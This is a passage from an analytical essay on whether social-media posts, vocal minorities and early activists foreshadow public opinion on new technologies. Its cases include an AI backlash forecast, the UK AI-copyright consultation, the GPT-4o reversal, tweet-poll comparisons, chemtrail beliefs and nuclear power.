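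Real people also see only part of the crowd. In a network version that Duncan Watts proposed in 2002, each person responds to the share of their own contacts who have joined, so the outcome also depends on who knows whom. In such models, a small shock can set off a large cascade, but this is rare.

Earlier arguments may change how a population responds to a shock. Bauer and Gaskell note that at another time, people might soon have forgotten the arrival of genetically modified soya in Europe in 1996 and the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997. These events became symbols of a wider controversy because public concern about biotechnology had been building since the early 1970s. This is plausible, but it is much easier to see afterwards that people were ready to react. Kasperson and colleagues left open whether a theory like theirs would ever predict which controversies follow a new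 risk.

Thresholds also describe what people do in public, which can differ from what they think. Someone who would never be the first to criticize a popular product at work may still tell an anonymous pollster that they dislike it. In that case, a sudden wave of hostile posts might reveal opposition that a survey would have found earlier.

### Miller's forecast of a backlash against AI

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller applied this view to AI in May 2023, in an entry for an essay contest. The contest was about how likely someone is to develop artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can, by January 2043. Miller argued that forecasters had focused on the technical difficulty and neglected the chance that the public would come to see the work as evil.

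Miller expected the backlash to start among a few experts who feared that AI could destroy humanity and among journalists worried about more immediate harms. It would then grow into a global, sustained and well-organized movement. The triggers would include lost jobs, sexual uses of AI such as deepfake pornography, and AI-assisted violence. Miller thought job losses would probably provoke a backlash within 5 to 20 years. White-collar professionals might lose their jobs first, and they are educated and politically engaged and would have time to organize.

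All three mechanisms appear in the forecast. The professionals are critics who encounter the harm early. The public already has images to associate with that harm from films such as *The Terminator*, and Miller expected news outlets to cover each new scandal in whatever way provoked the most outrage. As the moral stigma spread by association, researchers would leave the field, investors and suppliers would withdraw, and governments would find it easier to pass strict laws. Miller concluded that artificial general intelligence would then be much less likely by 2043.

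Miller called the likelihood of a backlash strong enough to slow AI "fairly high" but did not give a number. Miller had also asked Twitter followers to estimate the chance of a strong, organized backlash within 20 years, and 69% of the 1,106 who gave an estimate put it above 20%. Miller warned that the result was unrepresentative because only about 1% of followers had voted and most followers seemed to be male and college-educated.

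Miller predicted that the public would turn against AI and that this would make its researchers outcasts and drive investors away. American opinion had soured on AI by 2026, which fits the first prediction, although part of the anger was about data centers, which Miller had not named as a trigger. The change in opinion doesn't establish the second prediction, because people can dislike a technology without shunning its researchers or scaring off its investors. Some readers of the essay raised similar doubts at the time. One replied that people would blame the makers of offensive applications and not AI as a whole, and another that the short-term benefits would be too great for a backlash to slow development.

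Miller replied that moral stigma had already slowed behavior genetics and intelligence research by deterring students and cutting off funding. Miller attributed this to left-wing activists, and did not claim that most of the public had ever turned against either field.

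## The view that a vocal minority can decide outcomes without a majority

If Miller is right about behavior genetics, a few activists held back a whole field without winning over the public, and a forecaster who watched only surveys would have missed it. People who hold the third view think such outcomes are normal. The public almost never votes on a technology. Legislators, regulators and executives decide what happens to it, and they hear mostly from people who speak up.

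Legislators may side with a vocal minority even when they know exactly how small it is, not only when they mistake it for a majority. Suppose 60% of the voters in a district mildly like a technology, 10% hate it and the rest have no view. Half of those who hate it would vote against a legislator for supporting it, but only one in fifty of those who like it would do so for opposing it. The legislator would then lose 5% of the voters by siding with the majority, but only 1.2% by siding with the minority.

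An accurate poll would change the mistaken legislator's mind but not the calculating one's. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, cite field experiments in which a single poll of constituents changed how legislators voted, so some legislators probably are mistaken. A few dozen phone calls from constituents also had an effect, though calls might sway either kind.

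### What politicians think their constituents want

In October 2014, Broockman and Skovron surveyed about 1,800 state legislators and candidates for state legislatures, roughly a fifth of the people they had invited. Each politician estimated what percentage of the people in their district would agree with statements about disputed policies. The researchers compared the estimates with the answers of 56,200 Americans to nearly identical questions in a large academic survey. (That survey used an opt-in panel, but its national averages were close to those of other surveys.)

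| Policy | Actual support in the average district (%) | Politicians' average estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84 | 48 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57 | 39 |
| Same-sex marriage | 57 | 50 |
| Abortion always allowed as a matter of choice | 55 | 46 |
| Legal status for some undocumented immigrants | 46 | 37 |
| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 44 | 47 |
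| Police may question anyone they think is in the country illegally | 38 | 50 |

On all seven policies, politicians thought their constituents were more conservative than they were. Republicans' estimates were further off, but Democrats made the same mistake on six. People who are unsure of a percentage often guess something near 50, which may explain part of the error on background checks. That habit can't explain why politicians estimated support for an assault rifle ban at 39% when it was 57%.

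The politicians knew which districts were more liberal, and their estimates of support rose with actual support from one district to the next. But their estimates for the liberal policies were too low almost everywhere, so they misjudged what the majority wanted.

Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians hear too much from conservatives. In a 2008 survey, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say that they had contacted their member of the US House of Representatives. About 16% of people opposed background checks, but politicians thought that 52% did. If politicians had judged opinion only by who contacted them, the formula for participation skew implies that opponents would have needed to make contact nearly six times as often per person as supporters to produce that error. A 39% gap would have made opposition look like roughly 21%. Opponents of gun control are well organized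 and may be far more active than Republicans in general, so contact could still be the main cause, but the gap between the parties is too small to show that it is.

The misperception has held up better in later research than this explanation of it. For *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative* (2023), Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues interviewed 866 members of national and regional parliaments in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. On average across the policies, 81% of the politicians overestimated how conservative the public was. On immigration, however, Canadian and German politicians thought the public was more liberal than it was.

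Pilet and colleagues then tested the explanation more directly. They asked citizens what they thought of each policy and whether they had contacted a politician in the past year. Only on pensions had people with conservative views consistently contacted politicians more often than people with liberal views. The Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* discusses a later study that points to another cause, elites' assumption that the public agrees with them. That study also found less support for the idea of an overall conservative bias.

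These studies show that elected politicians can misjudge public opinion by 20 or 30 points on issues that people have argued about for decades. They presumably know even less about opinion on a technology that is a year old. But the studies don't show that politicians' errors lean toward the views of whoever is loudest online. If politicians mostly project their own views onto the public, a legislator who likes AI will underestimate the opposition to it, however many angry posts there are.

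### How a few voices become "the public" in the news

Politicians also learn about public opinion from journalists, some of whom learn about it from social media. For *Social Media as Public Opinion*, McGregor analyzed news stories about the 2016 US presidential election and interviewed journalists. In *Watching the Democratic debate tonight with Twitter on the little screen*, McGregor warns that journalists present a skewed picture of the public when they generalize from their own Twitter timelines or treat attention on Twitter as public attention. A journalist can then show a much larger audience a post that a few hundred people have seen, as an example of what voters think.

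Even a careful journalist can make a minority view seem more common than it is by trying to be fair. In *Special Interests and the Media*, the economist Jesse Shapiro (2014) models a journalist who asks one randomly chosen expert about an issue and then asks the opposing side for a comment. Each side can pay to have its own expert ready. This costs more when the real experts all agree, because the hired expert loses professional standing by contradicting them.

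If the stakes are modest, a side hires an expert only when experts are divided, so a story with two sides is a sign of real disagreement. If the stakes are high enough, both sides always have an expert ready, so every story has two sides and the reader learns nothing about what most experts think. Shapiro's main example is climate change. Nearly all active climate researchers accepted that humans were warming the planet, but in 2010 only 52% of Americans said that most scientists believed global warming was happening.

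Shapiro's model is about expert opinion, but the same habit of quoting both sides equally can distort coverage of public opinion. A journalist can find a critic of a new product on social media in minutes. The story will then quote one critic and one supporter, whether the public is split 50–50 or 90–10.

### The British consultation on AI and copyright

Some governments hold public consultations and count the responses. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the UK government consulted on whether AI companies should need permission to train their models on copyrighted work. It preferred to let them use the work unless the owner opted out. The government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the breakdown of the 10,112 responses submitted through its online portal.

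| Option | Share of portal responses (%) |
|---|---|
| Require a license in all cases | 88 |
| Leave the law as it is | 7 |
| Allow training unless the owner opts out (the government's preference) | 3 |
| Allow training with no opt-out | 0.5 |
| No preference given | 1.5 |

Even if every response had come from a different person, only about one British adult in 5,000 would have taken part. Over 3,000 responses used templates from interest groups, but the templates probably affected the result much less than who took part did. If all 3,000 came through the portal and supported compulsory licenses, removing them would still leave support at about 83%. The government noted that the result partly reflected the many replies from individual creators and the creative industries, while most technology companies wanted one of the two options that allowed training.

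Some news outlets were less careful. TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* said in its headline that just 3% of the public agreed with the government. MusicRadar's *The government must now unilaterally drop its anti-creator, anti-business proposal* reported that "the public" had advised ministers to tighten the rules.

The British public seems to have agreed with the creators on payment. InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results* reports a YouGov poll of 2,221 adults in which 67% wanted companies to have to pay creators for the content they used and 9% did not. The poll was opt-in, but the 58-point gap is far larger than the usual errors of such polls. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, based on what it calls a nationally representative survey of 2,774 adults, also found that people put protection ahead of economic opportunity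 when they had to choose between the two on copyright.

A publisher commissioned the YouGov poll. A poll for CCIA, a trade association for technology companies on the other side of the dispute, was more favorable to AI companies. *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (CCIA, 2026) reports that supporters of letting AI models learn from publicly available online content outnumbered opponents by 14 points. The two results are compatible, because someone can be happy for AI to learn from public websites and still think the company should pay. Neither poll asked people to choose among the government's four options, so the share of the public that agreed with the 88% is unknown.

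In March 2026, the UK government gave up its preferred option. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in AI and in other countries' laws. Mass opinion had changed much less than the policy. For *Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to ‘scrape’ content* (2024), YouGov surveyed 5,406 British adults two months before the consultation opened. When it asked 9,816 adults the same question in March 2026, the share choosing each of the five answers had changed by no more than 4 percentage points.

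A forecaster would have learned more about this decision from the creators' campaign, which musicians such as Elton John and Dua Lipa supported, than from another survey. But some AI companies and researchers also disliked the option, because they thought it would leave Britain with stricter rules than other countries. And since most people apparently wanted creators to be paid, this was probably a case of an organized minority winning something the majority mildly agreed with. Only a case in which the majority disagreed with the minority would show that a minority can win without majority support.

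### State bans on weather modification

American bans on weather modification look more like a minority's victory. In 2024, Tennessee banned the release of chemicals into the air to change the temperature, the weather or the intensity of sunlight. Florida and Louisiana passed bans in 2025. Florida made weather modification a felony with a fine of up to $100,000, and told its environment department to collect reports from residents who suspect it is happening.

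Much of the pressure for such laws comes from people who believe that the white trails behind aircraft, which are condensed water vapor, are chemicals sprayed on purpose ("chemtrails"). Only about one American in ten firmly believes this. A forecaster who used that figure to estimate support for a ban would have given the bills little chance.

However, people can support a ban without sharing the belief behind it. Someone who thinks chemtrails are nonsense may still dislike the idea of a company dimming the sun over Tennessee. Without a survey in these states on the bans themselves, it is impossible to tell whether the legislators defied the majority or did something most people would have accepted.

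The bans were also easy to pass because hardly anyone in these states was trying to change the weather, so few people had a reason to fight the bills. Utah has more to lose from a broad ban because the state pays for cloud seeding to add to its snow and water supply. Fluoridation is a better test of a minority's power, because millions of people already drink fluoridated water. Utah and Florida banned it in 2025, although more American adults favor it than oppose it.

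### The return of GPT-4o

A company can understand its customers correctly and still give in to a few of them. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users were furious and filled Reddit and X with complaints. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had grown attached to its warm manner. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would be able to choose GPT-4o again.

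ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so the people who complained can only have been a tiny fraction of them. But they included paying customers who used the product heavily and could cancel at once. Bringing back the old model took some computing power and caused OpenAI some embarrassment, while users who preferred GPT-5 lost nothing. Under those conditions, a company might reasonably give in without asking what the majority thought.

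These protesters liked an AI model so much that they fought to keep it. An analyst who counted their posts only as hostile to OpenAI might have correctly predicted the company's reversal but wrongly concluded that the protesters disliked AI.

### Whether the victories last

Skeptics of the third view reply that a minority's victory is fragile if most people are indifferent to it or benefit from the product. Once the protesters get tired, nobody else will defend what they won, and the company or industry that gave way will still have the same reasons to pursue its original plan.

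This is roughly what happened with GPT-4o. When Altman agreed to bring it back, he said OpenAI would watch usage before deciding how long to keep it. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and it removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13. Its remaining fans protested again, without success. The 0.1% figure understates how many people had once cared about the model, because by then only paying subscribers could select it and everyone else used a newer one by default. Still, an August 2025 forecast that the protest would save GPT-4o would have been correct for about six months.

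The weather-modification bans seem more durable, in large part because few people lose anything by them, which also made them easy to pass. Most people are indifferent to the bans, but nobody has much reason to campaign for their repeal. That indifference would make Florida's ban fragile if a company wanted to test ways of reflecting sunlight there, or if farmers wanted cloud seeding during a drought, because the ban would then have organized opponents for the first time.

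The British creators' victory is harder to judge because they blocked a change but did not get the one they had asked for, a law requiring a license in all cases. The government says it won't reform copyright until it is confident that the reform will meet its aims, and the law firm Osborne Clarke notes that all options remain open. Delay helps the creators, who prefer the existing law to the proposed one. But the government could still return to a broad exception, and AI developers have a strong financial interest in asking for one.

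CCIA expects the politics to shift in its favor as more people use AI. In its poll, 68% of voters said they used AI assistants. Among AI users, supporters of letting models learn from online content outnumbered opponents by 37 points, compared with 14 points among all voters. If the 68% are the users in this comparison, opponents must have outnumbered supporters by about 35 points among everyone else. This gap doesn't show that using AI changes people's minds, because people who already liked the idea of AI probably took it up first. Those who start using it later, perhaps because their employer tells them to, may keep their doubts, as many game developers have.

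## Do online posts and surveys agree when they are compared directly?

Researchers can't tell from posts alone how much a skewed feed misrepresents public opinion. They have to compare the posts with survey answers on the same subject from about the same time. Even then, the two may match by chance, or they may differ because the people posting are unlike the public or because the analyst misread the posts.

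### Eight political events

*Twitter Reaction to Events Often at Odds with Overall Public Opinion* (Mitchell and Hitlin, 2013) compared the tone of tweets with national polls after eight American political events in 2012 and early 2013. The study used software to sort the statements in up to three days of public tweets about each event. Tweets and polls matched for only two events: Mitt Romney's choice of Paul Ryan as his running mate, and the Supreme Court ruling that upheld President Obama's health care law.

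| Event | Tweets: positive / negative (%) | Survey: positive / negative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Obama's re-election | 77 / 23 | 52 / 45 |
| Court ruling against California's ban on same-sex marriage | 46 / 8 | 33 / 44 |
| Obama's 2012 State of the Union speech | 21 / 40 | 42 / 27 |
| Supreme Court ruling on the health care law | about even | 36 / 40 |

Tweets about the re-election leaned the same way as public opinion but overstated the level by 25 points. Tweets about the same-sex marriage ruling and the State of the Union leaned the opposite way from public opinion. They were more liberal than the public about the ruling and more conservative about the speech.

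People who posted news on Twitter in 2012 were younger than the public and more likely to be Democrats, but this did not produce a constant liberal tilt that an analyst could correct for. If the gaps between Twitter and the surveys came entirely from one side posting more than the other, people who were happy about the re-election posted about 2.9 times as often as people who were unhappy, while people who disliked the speech posted about three times as often as people who liked it. Applying the re-election correction to the speech would have lowered the estimated share who liked it, among those with a view, from 34% to 15%, compared with 61% in the survey.

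Mitchell and Hitlin suggest that different people tweet about different subjects. The re-election drew nearly 14 million tweets in two days, while the marriage ruling drew far fewer, probably from people who cared a great deal about it. An analyst therefore can't estimate a platform's skew on one controversy and assume it will be the same on the next.

### Tweets about jobs

Testing whether opinion shifts in online posts before it shifts in surveys requires tracking both for months or years. Consumer confidence suits this well because pollsters have asked Americans the same questions about the economy for decades.

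O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010), in *From Tweets to Polls*, searched a billion tweets from 2008 and 2009 for those containing the word "jobs". For each day, they divided the number of these tweets with a positive word by the number with a negative word, then averaged the results over the preceding weeks. This score had a 0.73 correlation with Gallup's daily survey of economic confidence, which rose to 0.79 when the score was averaged over a longer period. The correlation was higher when the tweets came before the survey than when they came after it, so the tweets looked like a leading indicator.

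The same researchers then tried to forecast the Gallup index a month ahead. Forecasts from tweets had a correlation of 0.775 with the actual figures, while forecasts from the index's past values did slightly better, at 0.804. Using both raised the correlation only to 0.810, so the tweets would have added almost nothing for someone who already had the earlier survey results.

The result also depended on the exact word. Tweets with "job" in the singular had a correlation of only 0.10 with the Gallup index, and tweets with "economy" 0.07. Tweets about Obama tracked his approval rating in 2009 (0.725) but not his support in the 2008 election polls (−0.08). The number of tweets that mentioned his opponent, John McCain, rose and fell with support for Obama, which is a good reason not to treat the number of mentions as a measure of approval.

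In *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*, Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues (2019) closely reproduced the early result with a different collection of tweets. They found a correlation of 0.65 with the University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index, compared with the 0.64 found by O'Connor and colleagues. But some of Conrad's team had already noticed that the relation disappeared in data from after 2011, and the team wanted to know why.

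The researchers first suspected that irrelevant tweets were the problem, since "jobs" also appears in tweets about Steve Jobs. They sorted the tweets by subject, expecting those about economic news or people's own work to track the survey best. In 2008 and 2009, the correlation with the survey's index was only 0.17 for news tweets and −0.23 for tweets about people's own work. Job advertisements had the highest correlation, at 0.71. Advertisements might conceivably track confidence, because companies post more of them in good times, but their correlation fell to −0.24 when the researchers calculated the daily score differently.

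The choice of formula mattered just as much for the tweets as a whole. Let $P$ be the number of positive tweets on a day, $N$ the number of negative ones and $T$ the total.

| Daily score | Correlation with the Michigan index, 2008–2009 |
|---|---|
| $P/N$ | 0.65 |
| $P/(P+N)$ | 0.48 |
| $(P-N)/T$ | 0.00 |

All three are reasonable ways to score a day. The first two rank days in the same order, but $P/N$ becomes very large when there are few negative tweets, so a handful of unusual days can dominate it. The third also depends on how many tweets contain no positive or negative words. If O'Connor and colleagues had chosen the third, they would have reported that tweets about jobs were unrelated to consumer confidence.

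Conrad and colleagues then looked at each year separately. The correlations were 0.21 in 2008, 0.66 in 2009, −0.03 in 2010 and 0.54 in 2011, then 0.02, 0.28 and 0.41 in the next three years. The relation had been unstable from the start, rather than fading after 2011.

The tweets' apparent lead over the survey was also suspicious, because the correlation generally grew as the researchers shifted the tweets further ahead, up to 100 days. Twitter users might form opinions a few days before everyone else, but there is no obvious reason why they would do so three months early.

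Finally, they counted how often the tweets and the survey moved in the same direction from one period to the next. A shared long-term trend has little effect on this measure. The two moved together on 47% of days and in 52% of weeks, about what chance would produce. They moved together in 70% of months, but only 61% if each month began on the second instead of the first.

They concluded that the original relation was probably chance. Consumer confidence fell through 2008 and began to recover in early 2009, so almost any series with one dip at about the same time would have correlated highly with it. Two years of daily figures therefore provide much less evidence than hundreds of independent observations would.

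Other studies of consumer confidence have found posts more useful. Lehrer, Xie and Zeng (2021), in *Does High Frequency Social Media Data Improve Forecasts*, scored Twitter messages hour by hour with a deep learning model and found that this greatly improved forecasts of a consumer confidence index. They tested the forecasts on data they had not used to fit their models, which makes a chance correlation a much less likely explanation. This is the best evidence that posts can improve forecasts of survey results.

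Even a close match can be temporary. Conrad and colleagues describe an index built from tweets with words such as "fired" and "axed". From 2011 it closely tracked American claims for unemployment insurance, but the two diverged in mid-2014 and had not come back together when the paper appeared five years later.

Posts can also match a survey closely but change after it does. In the Netherlands, Daas (2014) found a correlation of up to 0.9 between the sentiment of public posts and consumer confidence over three and a half years, but the posts probably changed about a week after confidence did. A statistics office could still use the posts to publish results before the official survey figures came out. *Social media data reveals signal for public consumer perceptions* similarly proposes using posts so that pollsters can run their surveys less often.

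Opinion on a new technology is harder to predict than consumer confidence, because nearly everyone has some experience of the economy and a monthly survey lets forecasters notice when their model stops working.

### The same people on Twitter and in a survey

When tweets and polls disagree, it is usually hard to tell whether the people tweeting were unrepresentative or the analyst misread their tweets. In *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by comparing tweets and survey answers from the same 1,129 Americans, who had been surveyed in 2020 or early 2021 and had volunteered their Twitter usernames. The topics were Donald Trump and three responses to the COVID-19 pandemic: masks, lockdowns and vaccines.

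Five of the researchers read 1,372 of these people's tweets and judged whether each writer was for, against or neutral. Two of them read each tweet, and a third settled disagreements. None knew how the writer had answered the survey.

Leaving aside people who were neutral in the survey, over 90% of those whose tweets seemed hostile to masks, vaccines or lockdowns, or favorable to Trump, had answered the same way. But about 30% of those whose tweets seemed favorable to masks or vaccines had given a hostile answer, and about 25% of those who seemed to oppose Trump had chosen him. The researchers had deliberately sampled similar numbers of supporters and opponents, so such errors would be rarer in a population with few opponents.

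Some of these people had changed their minds. Most of the vaccine tweets were about getting vaccinated, and a person who rejected the vaccine in a survey may have accepted it months later. But changes of mind can't explain all the mismatches, because two survey answers from the same person agreed much more often than a survey answer and a tweet did, even when the gap in time was the same. Where the two differed, people consistently looked more liberal on Twitter than in the survey. Some may have been reluctant to post conservative views on a platform that was then mostly liberal.

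For lockdowns, the readers often couldn't tell what a tweet implied about policy. Many parents complained about homeschooling while supporting the lockdown that made it necessary. Similarly, someone who complains about a chatbot's mistakes may use it every day and oppose any restriction on it.

The readers were worst at identifying people in the middle. On vaccines, 44% of survey respondents were neutral, meaning they were neither vaccinated nor extremely likely or extremely unlikely to get vaccinated. On lockdowns, 37% were neutral. The readers recognized almost none of these people as neutral from their tweets. A large language model might read tweets faster than five researchers, and perhaps better, but it can't detect doubts that people never posted.

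Joseph and colleagues conclude that people seem to tweet once they have made up their minds, whereas surveys can catch them while they are still deciding. If so, surveys may show a change in opinion before online posts do, rather than posts giving the early warning. However, the order in this study is partly a result of timing, because the researchers surveyed people about vaccines before any were available, and most of the tweets came once distribution had begun.

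### Driverless cars and the reasons people give

Posts may be a better guide to people's reasons than to how many people share them. In Switzerland, where citizens regularly vote on policy questions, researchers followed more than 50,000 Twitter users and their most active followers through 2019 and 2020. Tweets about the votes contained much the same arguments as responses to a representative survey. When the arguments differed, particular groups had dominated the online discussion or the question was complicated. But heavy discussion of an issue on Twitter did not systematically make it more important to the public.

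Swiss voters probably did not learn these arguments on Twitter, since only a few of them use social media as a key source of information when they vote, according to *Political opinion forming* by the Center for Democracy Studies Aarau. Tweeters and survey respondents presumably heard the same campaigns. A new technology has no official ballot question and often no organized campaign on either side, so online and offline arguments about it may have less in common.

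*Using Data from Reddit, Public Deliberation, and Surveys to Measure Public Opinion* (Chen and Tomblin, 2021) compares Reddit posts about autonomous vehicles with surveys and with the results of public deliberation, in which citizens discuss a subject with one another. The Reddit posts helped explain issues that came up in the surveys, and they revealed the opinions of people with specialized knowledge and an unusual perspective on the technology.

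Companies can learn from reading the posts, because a person who knows a lot about driverless cars may spot a problem that a thousand randomly chosen adults would miss. But that knowledge also makes the person atypical, so counting such posts is a poor way to measure public opinion.

Deliberation can also reveal neglected concerns. CSPO's *Rethinking Science, Policy* describes a project, involving Tomblin, that let citizens raise their own concerns about self-driving vehicles instead of reacting to a list. Some of the results surprised the organizers, who warned that focusing on safety can crowd out economic and social issues. Surveys also find those concerns when researchers ask about them. HealthDay's *Most Americans Say They Don't Trust Driverless Cars* (2026) reports a late 2021 survey of 4,631 American adults in which more than 60% said they would not ride in a driverless car, about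 85% expected the cars to lead to job losses, and nearly half thought they could widen the income gap.

Pew Research Center (2022) found that 44% of American adults thought widespread use of driverless cars would be a bad idea for society, 26% thought it would be a good idea, and 29% were not sure. If the unsure people never posted and everyone else posted equally often, 63% of posts would be critical. The silence of the undecided would therefore be enough to make a minority view look like a large majority view online, even if critics were no more likely to post than supporters.

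Chen and Tomblin compared what people say about driverless cars, but did not test whether Reddit users changed their minds before the public did. Surveys on solar geoengineering exist from several years, so researchers can at least try to test whether online opinion changes first.

### Solar geoengineering and chemtrails

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reducing the sunlight that reaches the ground, for example by releasing reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Scientists have studied it mainly with computer models, but people online often discuss it together with chemtrails, the supposed secret spraying of chemicals from aircraft.

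Tingley and Wagner (2017), in *Solar geoengineering and the chemtrails conspiracy on social media*, examined more than 5 million English-language posts from May 2008 to May 2017. Their software classified 61% as spreading the chemtrails theory, 8% as negative about geoengineering for other reasons, 6% as neutral reports on science and under 1% as positive. The remaining 25% were off topic, so about four in five on-topic posts were conspiratorial.

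In a survey of 1,000 Americans in late 2016, only 9% called the chemtrails claim "completely true", and another 19% called it "somewhat true". If believers wrote all the conspiratorial posts, the firm believers must have posted about 44 times as often per person as everyone else. Counting the "somewhat true" group as believers too brings this down to about 11 times. (This is only a rough calculation, since the posts came from English speakers anywhere, and perhaps from some bots.)

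The way the researchers searched for posts explains part of the gap. Their eleven search terms included "chemtrails" and "HAARP", an American research program that features in the chemtrails theory, so the search was more likely to find posts about the theory. Müller-Hansen and colleagues later found that 32% of tweets about one geoengineering method were conspiratorial, according to Buck, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States*. The share also varied by platform in Tingley and Wagner's data, where well over half of the tweets were conspiratorial but only 21% of public Facebook posts were.

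Buck and colleagues compare their 2024 survey with two earlier ones that used roughly the same wording to ask whether the government is secretly spraying people with harmful substances from aircraft.

| Year | Country | Completely true (%) | Partly or somewhat true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | US, Canada and UK | 2.6 | 14 |
| 2016 | US | 9 | 19 |
| 2024 | US | 9.9 | 10.3 |

A 2013 poll by Public Policy Polling also found that 5% of its American respondents believed in chemtrails.

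Conspiratorial posts about geoengineering must have become more numerous over the decade, because the total number of posts grew and the conspiratorial share showed no clear trend. Measured belief in a secret program also rose between 2010 and 2016, but surveys six years apart can't show whether posts or beliefs moved first. The rise may not be real, because the surveys differed. The 2010 survey covered three countries and offered "partly true" where the later ones offered "somewhat true". The 2016 respondents had also just answered ten minutes of questions about geoengineering, which may have made a secret program seem more plausible.

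Firm belief was 9% in 2016 and 9.9% eight years later, a difference well within sampling error. It should have kept growing if the conspiratorial majority online had been an early sign of where the public was heading. Over the same period, the share who answered "somewhat true" fell by almost half, and the share who were unsure rose from 25% to 39%.

There is no good evidence that online talk about chemtrails led belief in them, and the posts were a very poor guide to the level of belief. The conspiratorial share of tweets did start to fall around 2016, before the weaker form of belief did. But I would not read much into the fall in belief, because the survey question had changed from "Do you believe it is true" to "Is it true or false". The 2024 survey also deliberately included extra people from Alaska, West Virginia, Maine, Oklahoma and northeastern California, who made up about a third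 of the sample.

Even the 10% may be too high, because both American surveys used opt-in samples, which tend to exaggerate rare beliefs.

Believing in chemtrails is also different from opposing geoengineering, and opposition may have grown. Support for further research into geoengineering was 72% in the 2010 survey, 81% in the 2016 one and 33% in 2024, when 44% opposed it. Buck and colleagues warn against reading this simply as a collapse in support, because their survey first described risks such as damage to the ozone layer and agriculture. But a 2023 study with a very similar description found that 50% of Americans supported research and 16% opposed it, so the description probably doesn't account for the whole change.

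The conspiracy theory seems to explain little of this opposition. Before asking about research, Buck and colleagues asked people for the first thing that came to mind about solar geoengineering. Only 41 of 3,076 people (1.3%) mentioned chemtrails or something similar. About 47% called it risky or rejected it outright, often because they feared unintended consequences or thought nobody should interfere with nature. The description of the risks may have prompted some of these answers. Still, an analyst relying on the posts might have correctly expected hostility to geoengineering research, but would have been wrong about the reasons.

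## Did the public follow the activists on nuclear power, genetically modified food and fluoridation?

The campaigns against nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) food and fluoridation all began before social media. Their history can help show whether the public tends to join people who organize early against a technology, but not how online platforms affect this.

### Nuclear power

Most Americans liked nuclear power at first. In a telephone survey in spring 1960, 64% were positive about using it to produce electricity and 6% were negative, according to Walker's *Three Mile Island*, a history of the 1979 accident. Local protests had already begun. In 1958, a utility announced plans for a reactor at Bodega Bay, a fishing village north of San Francisco. *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism* (Piazza and Perretti, 2019) describes how a coalition that included ranchers, musicians and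 a marine biologist fought the project until the company gave up in 1964.

A national movement took another decade to form. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had only 200 to 300 members, challenged the emergency cooling systems of American reactors in 1971. Its leaders were disappointed by the press coverage, so in November 1972 they recruited the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who was far better known. Two years later, Nader told a conference of 750 activists that the country should stop building nuclear plants and shut down existing ones as fast as possible.

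In the mid-1970s, most of the public did not agree with the activists who opposed nuclear power. In an August 1975 Harris poll, 63% favored building more nuclear plants and 19% were against it. In 1976, voters in seven states rejected restrictions on nuclear power, in California by two to one. A 1973 prediction that the public would follow Nader would have seemed badly wrong by then.

The public showed some unease. In a June 1976 Gallup poll, 71% thought it important to build more plants, but 40% wanted existing plants to cut back operations until the government imposed stricter safety rules. In 1975, 39% believed a plant failure could cause a "massive nuclear explosion", which is physically impossible with the fuel these reactors use. Montana was an exception to the string of defeats in 1978, when 63% of its voters approved tight restrictions, although the state had no nuclear plants.

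On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* gives the Harris polls from before and after the accident, except for the 1975 figure, which comes from Walker.

| Date | Lead of supporters over opponents of new plants (points) |
|---|---|
| August 1975 | 44 |
| Shortly before the accident | 26 |
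| Just after the accident | 1 |
| August 1979 | 19 |
| October–November 1979 | Below zero in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 |

Supporters' lead over opponents of nuclear power shrank by 32 points between August 1975 and January 1980, and 18 points of that drop came before the Three Mile Island accident. In October 1978, Harris found for the first time that people clearly opposed a plant in their own community, by 56% to 35%. Another survey asked about this soon after the accident and found almost no change.

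This is the best evidence in the nuclear case that activists led opinion, because the public was moving toward their position before anything dramatic had happened. But nuclear power also had problems unrelated to protest. After the oil crisis of 1973, fuel and borrowing became more expensive, and demand for electricity grew more slowly than experts had expected. By late 1975, utilities had postponed 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants and canceled 9. Some people may have become less supportive of nuclear power because it no longer seemed cheap.

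Support in 1979 also changed with news coverage. It recovered as the accident left the headlines and dropped again in October, when a presidential commission published its report. This fits Mazur's hypothesis about news coverage.

In 1989, the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani argued that activists had given people a way to interpret the accident at Three Mile Island. They compared it with an earlier accident, in October 1966, when some of the fuel melted in the Fermi reactor near Detroit. The press took little notice. There was no national anti-nuclear movement yet, and journalists still wrote about nuclear power mainly as a story of progress. By 1979, critics had spent years arguing that the technology was escaping human control and that the companies behind it were accountable to nobody. According to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, these became the main ways of understanding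 Three Mile Island, and *Time* put the reactor on its cover with the headline "Nuclear Nightmare".

Nelkin similarly writes in *Some Social and Political Dimensions of Nuclear Power* that the Three Mile Island accident focused criticism that had been building for a decade. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, a thesis that adapts Gamson and Modigliani's method, also traces anti-nuclear arguments over the 34 years before the accident, including that nuclear power was a devil's bargain.

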